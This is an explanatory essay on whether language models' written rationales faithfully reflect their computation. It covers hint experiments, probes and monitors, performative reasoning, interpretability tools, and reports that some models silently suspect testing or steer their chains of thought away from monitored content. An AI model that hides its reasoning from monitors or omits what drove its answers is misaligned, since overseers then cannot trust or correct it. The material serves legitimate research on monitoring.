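Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, repeated Anthropic's test on thirty models, including much newer ones. Anthropic had written in its reports on newer Claude models that the test no longer worked because those models hardly used such hints. Redwood found that every model still followed them, though newer Claude models followed wrong hints less than older ones did. It couldn't reproduce Anthropic's figures for R1. R1 mentioned hints far more often than Anthropic had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but the rate was close to Anthropic's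 when the older Claude 3 Opus was.

Redwood also found that all thirty models mentioned wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the chance correction. A right hint counts only on questions that the model first got wrong, and the model sometimes gets these right on a second try without help. When Redwood removed every question that the model ever got right unaided, the gap shrank to 19 points but remained in all thirty models. An automated research system did most of this work, and the author gave the basic conclusions about an 85% chance of being right. For many of the newest models, Redwood had only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out a mention of the hint.

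### Does an omission make a rationale unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a rationale that omits a hint may only be incomplete, because any short text leaves out most of what happens inside a model. The study gave hints to three small models, and at least 80% of the rationales for answers that changed didn't mention them. In another test of those rationales, replacing the rationale with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model.

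This shows that some answers depended on rationales that omitted the hint, but not that those rationales reported what produced the answer.

The study's other argument uses repeated sampling, since a model that writes many rationales for the same hinted question may mention the hint in at least one. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 rationales mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. For hints in metadata or black squares, more attempts made little difference. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its rationales would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, but someone who reads just one of its rationales would miss the hint 87% of the time.

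A stronger reply is that the hints were too easy to use. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing out any steps or mentioning the hint. Anthropic acknowledged this limitation and suggested that harder tasks might make omissions less likely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the idea with clues to questions that the models couldn't otherwise answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. A chain of thought can therefore be a good way to catch complicated behavior even if it omits simple influences.

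Bürger and colleagues found a limit to this reassurance in a classification task. They gave Qwen3-8B a patient's details and asked it to choose one of ten thyroid conditions. They kept cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a rationale. They then removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least 1,000 rationales with and without it.

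The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The rationales almost never used either as a reason. Many models list all of a patient's details at the start, so the judge counted a detail only if the later reasoning used it. On a second medical dataset, with 48 possible diagnoses, rationales also often left out the influence of age and sex.

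To find out where the influence entered, the researchers took rationales that the model had written without the detail. They kept these rationales fixed and inserted the detail into the prompt at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have come through the rationale, even though the rationale did not mention the detail.

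These results are compatible with METR's. A model has to work out what a complicated clue means, and that working appears in the text, whereas a patient's sex needs no working out and can slightly shift many steps about something else. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to show up reliably only when using it takes many consecutive steps. They tested no model larger than 31 billion parameters, and they have not yet tested this prediction. If it is right, METR's finding gives little reassurance about most classification tasks, where the most likely hidden influences are simple, such as the word "charged".

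### Rationales that pass every other check

An unfaithful rationale can be sound, relevant and informative. Suppose the shop's model gets the message "You charged me for express delivery that I never chose". Without a note, it writes that the customer disputes a charge, and labels the message Billing. With the colleague's note, it labels the message Delivery and writes, "The customer received a delivery service they did not choose, and delivery options are handled by the Delivery team." This rationale is true, addresses a point that could decide the label, and adds a fact about how the shop works. The sorting procedure would not flag it, even though it omits the note that caused the label.

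Reading a rationale can help when a hidden influence pushes the model toward a wrong answer, because defending a wrong answer usually takes a false premise or a bad step, such as the claim that the Hohokam built the temple mounds. Some of the unreasonable rationales that Zhu and colleagues collected may have arisen this way, with the model giving a faulty argument for an answer it already favored for another reason. When the influence pushes toward a right answer, the model can give a good argument for it, and the reader has no error to find. Redwood's thirty models also mentioned the hint least in these cases.

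Someone who suspects a particular influence can test for it without access to the model's internals. In the shop, this means deleting the colleague's note and having the model label the message several more times. If the label usually goes back to Billing, the note mattered, even if the rationale doesn't mention it. To test for a leaning that nobody planted, the shop can adapt the reversed questions by asking the model whether a message belongs in Billing rather than Delivery, and then whether it belongs in Delivery rather than Billing.

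The test can also usefully include a detail that doesn't affect the label, such as the customer's favorite color. This control would catch a rationale that gets a perfect score by presenting every detail in the prompt, including every planted hint, as a reason.

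## Finding out when the model has settled on its answer

Planting a hint can reveal an influence that a rationale leaves out, but it doesn't show when the model settled on its answer. If the model settled on it before writing the first sentence, the rationale did not produce the answer, however well it reads. Researchers who have the model's weights can check for this by tracking its answer as it writes the rationale.

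### Three readings at each point in the text

A researcher can stop a chain of thought at any point and take three readings. A probe predicts the final answer from the model's activations. A forced early answer is what the model gives when made to answer at that point, as in the truncation tests. A monitor is a second model that reads only the text so far and reports which answer, if any, the first model has committed to in it.

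Here are invented readings for the shop's message "I was charged twice for one pair of headphones".

| Latest sentence of the rationale | Probe | Forced answer | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing written yet | Billing, 94% | Billing | No answer yet |
| "Let me go through the categories." | Billing, 95% | Billing | No answer yet |
| "It could be Delivery if a parcel went missing." | Billing, 95% | Billing | No answer yet |
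| "The complaint is about a payment, so this is Billing." | Billing, 98% | Billing | Billing |

The sentence about Delivery reads as if the question were still open, but the probe and the forced answer give Billing throughout. This is performative reasoning, text that reads as deliberation even though the model has already settled on its answer. It shows up when the probe and the forced answer indicate the final answer well before the monitor does. If all three had moved from doubt to Billing together, the text would have followed the decision as the model made it.

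### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) took these readings from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used MMLU exam questions, which mostly require recall, and the hardest GPQA science questions, which take several steps to answer. All the questions had four options.

They trained the probes to predict the answer the model eventually gave, right or wrong, using MMLU responses cut off at random points so that a probe would work at any length. A simple probe on one token's activations did little better than chance, so they used one that learns which earlier tokens to weigh most heavily. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could reply that the text did not yet point to an answer, which made it less likely to solve the question itself.

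On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers matched R1's final answer with high accuracy almost from the first step, long before the monitor could. On GPQA, all three readings started near chance and climbed gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarize the difference by comparing how fast the readings improve:

gap score = | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |

They calculate the slopes over each 5% of the text and average them. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over the whole text, while the monitor's rises steadily from 10% to 90%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, and the gap score is their difference, 0.6. If both rise by 60 points, the score is 0.

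| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The scores are differences in slope, so 0.417 does not mean that 42% of the reasoning was performative. A probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant margin would also score 0.

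R1 closely fits the description of performative reasoning on easy questions and genuine reasoning on hard ones. GPT-OSS fits it less well, because its score on the hard questions is more than half its score on the easy ones. Its responses also have fewer steps, which makes its slopes noisier.

Even on MMLU, R1 was not always certain from the start. The probe's confidence began above 90% and stayed there in 215 of 522 responses (41%). One of the clearest cases was a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence was already above 90% before R1 wrote anything, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

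Another MMLU question asks what the line "print tuple[0]" outputs in Python 3, where it is an error because "print" needs parentheses. The probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 began discussing the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to a new answer. A probe reading of 90% can therefore reflect a strong leaning that changes later in the text.

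The researchers also repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models from the same R1 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more accurately a probe could read the final answer at the start of the text. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. A small model may therefore have to work out an answer that a large one simply recalls. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models usually depended less on their rationales.

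### Does "wait" mean anything?

Reasoning models often write that they have made a mistake or want to reconsider. If they did so just as often when their answer was never in doubt, these remarks would look like a learned habit. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step in R1's MMLU responses where the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realization. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 consistently confident responses and 4.5% in the rest.

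Backtracking is therefore associated with real uncertainty, at least across whole responses. The abstract describes these steps as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief. That is hard to reconcile with a rate that falls by only about half in the confident responses, where about one step in 50 still expressed a doubt, a correction or a discovery that the probe did not register.

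The timing of these remarks is also unclear. On MMLU, but not on GPQA, R1 reconsidered about twice as often as it otherwise did in the ten steps after the probe's confidence in its favored answer moved by 20 points. In GPT-OSS, the remarks tended to come before the shifts, so writing "wait" may sometimes help cause a change of mind. These results changed substantially with different window lengths and thresholds, so a single "wait" in one rationale is weak evidence of whether the model changed its mind.

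### Stopping early

If the answer is settled, the model can stop writing. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. For R1, they report that stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy, so a model that had been right 90% of the time would be right about 87% of the time.

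These savings support the claim that much of the text on easy questions wasn't needed for the answer. They also show that half of the text on hard questions was barely needed, even though R1's gap score there was close to zero, so a rationale can contain genuine reasoning in its first half and very little in its second.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where the answer stops changing. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on two sets of math problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence in it, pᵢ, where p₀ is the confidence with no rationale and pₙ the confidence after the full one. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest rise in confidence:

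i* = the i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They also sorted each point into one of three stages, using a threshold halfway between p₀ and pₙ. The model has no guess at points below the threshold, and at points above it has either its final answer or a different one, which they call a mid-guess. For example, if an invented six-sentence rationale has p₀ = 0.20 and pₙ = 0.96, the threshold is 0.58.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
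|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Confidence | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Stage | No guess | No guess | Mid-guess | No guess | Final | Final | Final |

The largest rise, 0.63, comes with the fourth sentence, so that is the boundary.

Every rationale in which confidence rises has a largest rise, so finding a boundary proves little by itself. The evidence that the model commits suddenly is the size of the largest rise, which was typically 4.6 times the second largest in 3,119 of GPT-OSS-20B's rationales. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar single jump in their much smaller model.

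The boundary usually came well before the end. Gemma reached it after 13 to 23% of the text, depending on the dataset, and GPT-OSS after 43 to 68%. Scalena and colleagues call the remaining text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Much of it is hedging and rechecking.

To test this, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's rationales for AIME competition problems by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition they changed numbers only after the boundary. In the other they changed numbers before it, deleted everything after it, and asked for the answer.

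| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives changes before the boundary | Answer survives changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, although the comparison favors that result because the model could still read the intact first part when the later numbers were wrong. When half of the later numbers were changed, 28% of answers changed too. The model therefore doesn't ignore the later text, which normally doesn't change the answer but can if it contains enough errors.

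The earlier text also looks like work on the particular problem. When GPT-OSS wrote several rationales for the same math question, they tended to include the same mid-guesses. The median overlap was 0.71, where 1 means identical sets of guesses. Mere imitation of reasoning would be unlikely to produce this much overlap. Rationales with mid-guesses were also more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

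Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary's position depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task, while Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a strong effect. The choice of questions may explain much of this difference, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that the model answered correctly without a rationale, and performative reasoning should be most common on those questions.

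Text after the boundary may also have a use that neither study measures. A person who adds up a bill and then checks the sum will usually get the same total. In that case, forced answers during the check would never change, but the check would have caught an error. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless. A better test would plant an error before the boundary and see whether the model's usual rechecking corrects it.

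### Tracing a calculation through the network

A probe can show that an answer is present early, but not how the model reached it. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find out how. They break a model's activations into features, each of which responds to something recognizable, and map which features contribute to which others and to the output. They can then suppress a feature to check whether the output changes as the map predicts.

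In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced several short calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the root was 0.8, and the trace showed it working out the root, as its text stated.

Another problem replaced the root with the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not compute on its own. It wrote down a value anyway, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers then added a remark in which the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. This time the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The trace linked the 0.8 to the user's 4 and to the upcoming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the hinted answer. The cosine is about 0.755, which makes the correct answer 3.

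All of these rationales state a value, multiply it by 5 and round the result. A reader with a calculator could catch the false cosine, but could not tell whether the model had invented it or derived it from the hint. When given the hint, the model also wrote the steps in the opposite order to the one in which it computed them.

The researchers found a milder mismatch in a rationale written after the answer. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. That method is sound, but the trace showed that the model had used a different one, in which one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

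These few short examples come from one model, so they show that all of these things happen, but not how often. The researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Putting activations into words

Newer tools try to translate activations into readable text. One of them, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation at a given layer makes the model more likely to write later. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used it to build a detector called VERITAS in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They compared faithful and unfaithful rationales for the same questions and found the words that best separated them. On one dataset, words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were more active in the faithful rationales. A simple classifier judged new rationales by how strongly the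 lens detected such words at each layer and stage of the text.

The detector's average balanced accuracy was about 0.74, where guessing would score 0.50. An ordinary probe on the last token averaged about 0.64, and small language models that judged the text alone averaged about 0.54. Results were best on rationales with planted hints, at 0.85 or better, and worst on biomedical questions, at 0.62 to 0.64.

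VERITAS reveals less about a model's own computation than the paper's title suggests. The researchers fed finished rationales to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the two models' activations. Other models had written most of the rationales. The activations therefore mostly show how a model processes text it is given, and cannot show when the model that wrote the text settled on its answer. The lens is also imprecise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of the text positions it averages over add a lot of noise, and they offer a version that filters them out.

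Another approach describes activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down. These explanations also need checking, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The researchers checked their case studies by other methods.

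Anthropic used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations, because reading a model's text may catch fewer problems as more of its reasoning goes unwritten.

### What the readings leave open

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. A probe might read the customer's mood from the shop's model even if the mood had no effect on the label. To show that the model uses some information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

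Forced answers are a useful check on a probe because the model produces them itself. But they show the answer the model would give if it had to respond immediately, and forcing an answer may make it commit when it would otherwise have kept working. Neither method shows why the model decided early, which could be because of a crude cue such as the word "charged".

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice, math and logic questions and from models with public weights. None of the experiments covers everyday classification. Recall questions on MMLU are probably the closest match, since a model can often pick a label in a single pass. Someone who runs an open model can get a first impression from forced answers, without training a probe. If the label forced before the rationale's first sentence nearly always matches the final one, most of the rationales probably came after the decision.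 With only two labels, the match rate has to be well above half to support that conclusion.

### Reasoning in internal loops

All of these methods compare written text with hidden computation, and developers can change how much of the computation is hidden. In September 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) described reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer. An ordinary model passes the data for each token through its layers once, while a looped one runs some layers several times before producing the next token, and the intermediate results never become text.

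A looped model can produce readable text before its final answer, although Kahn writes that the answer is its only readable output. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that reusing layers adds computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would, and does not by itself suppress the written chain of thought. The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites the argument that running 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than running 64 layers once. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

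The reports therefore don't show that Astra has moved most of its reasoning into loops. Critics were more worried that OpenAI could easily raise the number of loops later, or that other companies would go further. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a rough measure of how many steps in a row a model can take without writing anything down.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, without reasoning in text, Astra can do a far wider range of tasks than earlier models could. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this with math problems, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without written working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested solved problems that would take 6 minutes at most.

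AISI's own summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes a general weakening of the properties that make it possible to monitor models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) links the trend to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If that is right, the trend would continue even without any loops.

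Astra can also control what it writes while it works. Researchers asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, and it still gave the correct answer. Across many such instructions, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought about 1,000 tokens long, versus 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is quite confident that changes to the architecture did not cause this.

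This control has a limit. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. So when a task is too hard to do silently, the written chain should still contain some of the work, as it did in R1's answers to GPQA questions. But fewer tasks are now that hard, and sorting a customer's message almost certainly isn't. It is best to assume that a model like Astra writes its rationale for such a label after making the decision, unless a test shows otherwise. Only the developer has the activations needed for a probe.

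## Judging between reasoning and imitation from the results

A model that settles on a label early may have chosen it well or badly. The shop's model might have taken in the meaning of a message in a single pass, or it might have reacted to the word "charged". A verdict on a rationale therefore has to choose between three hypotheses:

- Written reasoning: the model works out the answer in the text, and the answer depends on the steps it writes.
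- Silent reasoning: the model works out the answer in its activations and then writes a justification.
- Imitation: the model writes text in the form of reasoning, but no matching computation happens anywhere. The answer comes from a crude cue, a memory or a guess.

| Test | Written reasoning | Silent reasoning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Right answers mostly have sound steps, and wrong answers follow from a wrong step | Right answers usually have good arguments, and wrong ones often need a false premise | Bad steps are common and have little to do with whether the answer is right |
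| Added information | High if the task needs several steps | Anything from none to a lot | Usually low, unless the model has memorized a good argument |
| Accuracy gain | Large if the model can't do the task in one pass | About zero | About zero, or a loss |
| Dependence on the text | High, and the new answer follows from the edited step | Low | Low, or changes that don't match the edit |
| Mention of causes | Likely for influences that take working out, unreliable for simple ones | Unreliable | Unrelated to what mattered |
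| Early settling | The answer emerges as the steps do | Before the text begins | Early if a cue decides the answer, otherwise erratic |

A rationale can fit more than one hypothesis. For example, DeepSeek-R1 seemed to work out answers to hard science questions in its text, but barely needed the second half of that text.

The best evidence for written reasoning is that the answer depends on the text, especially when an edit changes the answer to exactly the value that the edited text implies. Soundness and added information are weaker evidence, because a model can write a good argument for an answer it has already chosen. Some results also overlap. If a model is right 95% of the time without a rationale, the accuracy gain from adding one must be small, most answers will stay the same when the text is removed, and most answers forced early will match the final ones. In that case, the three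 results together provide little more evidence than one of them alone.

Silent reasoning and imitation would produce similar results on most of these tests. Telling them apart requires extra items on which a crude cue would give the wrong answer.

### Two batches, two verdicts

Suppose someone runs an open model on 200 short questions, sorted into six types, and on 200 arithmetic problems, each with four operations on three-digit numbers. All the numbers here are invented.

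| Result | Question types | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Right without a rationale | 188 | 44 |
| Right with a rationale | 187 | 182 |
| Right only with / only without | 5 / 6 | 140 / 2 |
| Rationales: sound / trivial / unreasonable | 74 / 120 / 6 | 176 / 0 / 24 |
| Weaker model's accuracy without / with the rationale (final answer removed) | 90% / 91% | 12% / 79% |
| Answer changes after harmless rewording | 4% | 3% |
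| Answer changes after a change in content | 10% | 81% |
| Answer forced before the first sentence matches the final one | 94% | 23% |
| Answers moved by a planted hint / rationales that mention it | 30 / 5 | 4 / 1 |

On these question types, the rationales made no difference to accuracy and gave a weaker model almost no information. Replacing a rationale with one from a different question changed the label only 6 percentage points more often than rewording it did. The model's label was nearly always settled before it wrote anything, so written reasoning is a poor explanation for most of the batch.

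To choose between the other two hypotheses, the tester adds 50 questions whose first word is misleading, such as "What inventor gave his name to the diesel engine?", which starts with "What" but asks for a person. A rule based on first words gets 9 of these right, while the model gets 45 without writing a rationale. The tester concludes that the model is classifying the questions competently but silently, and that its rationales explain little. If the model had got only 12 right, the same 200 rationales would have looked like imitation.

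In the arithmetic batch, by contrast, most of the rationales are written reasoning, even though 24 contain a false step. In the editing test, the tester changed one intermediate number in each rationale. The answer changed in 162 problems, and in 150 of those it became exactly the number that follows from the altered step. There are thousands of possible answers, so this can't be a coincidence. In 26 of the other 38 problems, the model's output pointed out the wrong number and corrected it, so the altered number must have affected the output there too. The hint test changed only four answers, which is too few to add any evidence.

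### What one bad rationale is worth

People often have a single rationale and no way to run these tests. How much a bad rationale should change their minds depends on how likely it would be if the model were reasoning, and how likely it would be if the model were imitating reasoning.

Take a trivial rationale for an easy label. A competent classifier may have nothing to add, much as a person asked why "I loved this film" is positive might just repeat the sentence. Suppose a model that classifies competently in silence writes trivial rationales for 60% of easy labels, and an imitating model does so for 70%. If the reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of imitation, seeing a trivial rationale raises it to

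(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 11.5%

which is hardly any change.

An unreasonable rationale on a hard item is better evidence of imitation. If the model can't do the task in a single pass, it can't have worked out the answer silently, and the text doesn't contain valid reasoning that leads to it either. Suppose imitation produces an unreasonable rationale 80% of the time on such items, and real attempts at written reasoning do so 20% of the time. The same calculation then raises the probability of imitation from 10% to 31%. Imitation is a serious possibility, but a failed attempt at reasoning is still more likely.

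If the wrong answer follows from the wrong step, the model may well have used that step and reasoned badly. Running the model on the same item several more times also helps, because a misreading tends to produce the same mistake again, whereas imitation should produce unrelated arguments for different answers.

Zhu and colleagues found the 57 unreasonable rationales among cases they chose because the answer-only version of the model got them right, so these items were probably not too hard to answer without a written rationale. The argument from hard items is therefore weak for this sample, which is the one that led to the remark about mimicry.

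### The case that traces are learned style

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They ask whether the prompt and the text together lead logically to the answer, beyond changing the probabilities of the next words, rather than whether the text resembles human thought. They think models may have picked up phrases such as "wait a minute" from human writing as cultural routines, and that any passage a person can follow may be readable by accident.

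Their best evidence is the maze experiments, in which small models trained on search records from the wrong mazes still found correct paths. They also describe a model trained on complicated mazes that was given an empty grid. The search should have been trivial, but the model often wrote extremely long traces, sometimes until it reached its length limit, so the length of a trace is not a reliable sign of how much work a problem needs. They report that in question answering, training on incorrect traces with correct answers even beat training on correct traces.

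They suggest that the text works as an addition to the prompt. If T is the task and A is the added text, then all A has to do is satisfy

P(model solves T given T + A) > P(model solves T given T alone)

and nothing in this requires A to make sense to a person. That is true, but valid steps would satisfy the inequality too, so it doesn't count against written reasoning. It also gives no reason to expect that changing one number in A will change the answer to the value that follows from that number. Where edits have that effect, as in the invented arithmetic batch, the meaning of the text matters.

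The maze result is also weaker in a model already trained on language, such as Qwen3-8B, which did no better with swapped records than with paths alone. R1 used phrases of doubt more often when its answer was less settled, so these phrases are not purely decorative.

Their practical warning is better supported than the general claim. In a study they describe, people who could not check an answer trusted it more when they saw a reasoning trace or a summary of one, whether or not the answer was right. Someone with only rationales as evidence is in the same position.

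### The case from failures on larger puzzles

If a model has learned a method, it should be able to apply it to a larger version of the same problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested this with four puzzles and a program that checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

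Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and beyond some size both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training, which would mean familiarity matters more than difficulty.

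Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of this came from the test design. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the test counted these puzzles as failures. For the Tower of Hanoi, listing every move for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, at about 10 per move, but Claude's limit was 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models nearly always got it right, though in only a small number of trials. Programs for this puzzle are common on the web, so the models could have recalled one.

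In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the towers with the most disks, and pointed out that the models failed long before they reached their token limit. With eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A constant error rate wouldn't explain this, because a model that made one error per 40 moves would finish a 31-move puzzle only about 46% of the time, and Claude nearly always finished it. The error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

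A replication supports parts of both sides. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removes the problem of length. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. But it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

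These experiments show that the models failed at puzzle sizes we would expect someone who understood the puzzle to handle. They don't show that the text they wrote for the puzzles they solved was imitation. Even a person who reliably does long division with four digits may lose track with forty. The models tested are all from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes at which they failed are out of date.

### The case that imitation can become reasoning

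In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that reasoning and imitation are compatible. They define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it can be purely behavioral. Reasoning models first learn to imitate people who think out loud. Further training refines this until a model, unlike a parrot, can learn from what it has just said, using its own text to test an approach, notice an error and try again. They add that children also learn much of their reasoning by copying others before they understand the principles, and that adults often use methods they could not justify.

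Kempt and Lavie concede that the result is brittle. Models lack grounding in the physical world and make mistakes that common sense would prevent, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

Evidence from inside models gives their account some support. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared reasoning models with the base models they were trained from. They identified 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step for each model, such as checking a result, and for each kind found a direction in the base model's activations that would produce it. Then they had the base model generate text. When the two models predicted different next words, they used a classifier taken from the reasoning model to select which kind of step to push the base model toward.

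For models trained purely by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gap in math accuracy while changing only 5 to 12% of tokens. Apparently, the base models had already learned to carry out the steps by predicting text, and reinforcement learning mainly taught them when to use them. However, the reasoning model had to run alongside the base model to supply the timing, so it may also have passed on some of its own progress.

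For models trained on another model's traces, the method recovered only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues think such training gives the model new mechanisms instead. Zhu and colleagues' model learned from another model's rationales, so the more encouraging result may not apply to it.

The behavioral definition is reasonable, and it makes "only mimics" a poor objection to a model that reliably solves new problems. But it doesn't settle whether a particular rationale contains the reasoning. A model that sorts questions silently and then writes a restatement may count as a reasoner under this definition, but the restatement doesn't show how it chose the label. Quanta Magazine uses a narrower definition, in which reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. That definition fits the arithmetic batch well but is hard to apply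 to a label that takes one step.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Events in 2026 ruled out the broadest version of the imitation hypothesis, that language models can't produce valid reasoning at all. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. As Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, it concerns two quantities that one can calculate from an n × n table of numbers. The determinant needs a number of additions and multiplications that grows only like a power of n. The conjecture was that the other quantity, the permanent, needs more than any power of n. Anthropic's models proved that it needs at least

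exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations for some constant c above zero. Any power nᵏ equals exp(k × log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k × log n however large k is, so the permanent is indeed harder. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Both proofs come with versions that the proof checker Lean accepts. The problem was open, so the models had no known proof to copy. Three days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced that the company's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Nobody could produce such proofs by copying how mathematics looks. A checker lets a system retry each step until it passes, but the system still has to work out which steps are worth proving.

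That is strong evidence about what the models can do but weak evidence about any particular rationale, because a published proof leaves out everything that failed the checker. According to Aaronson, by November 20 nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, but several results without one had not held up. Convincing mathematical text from a strong model can still be wrong, like some of the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues checked.

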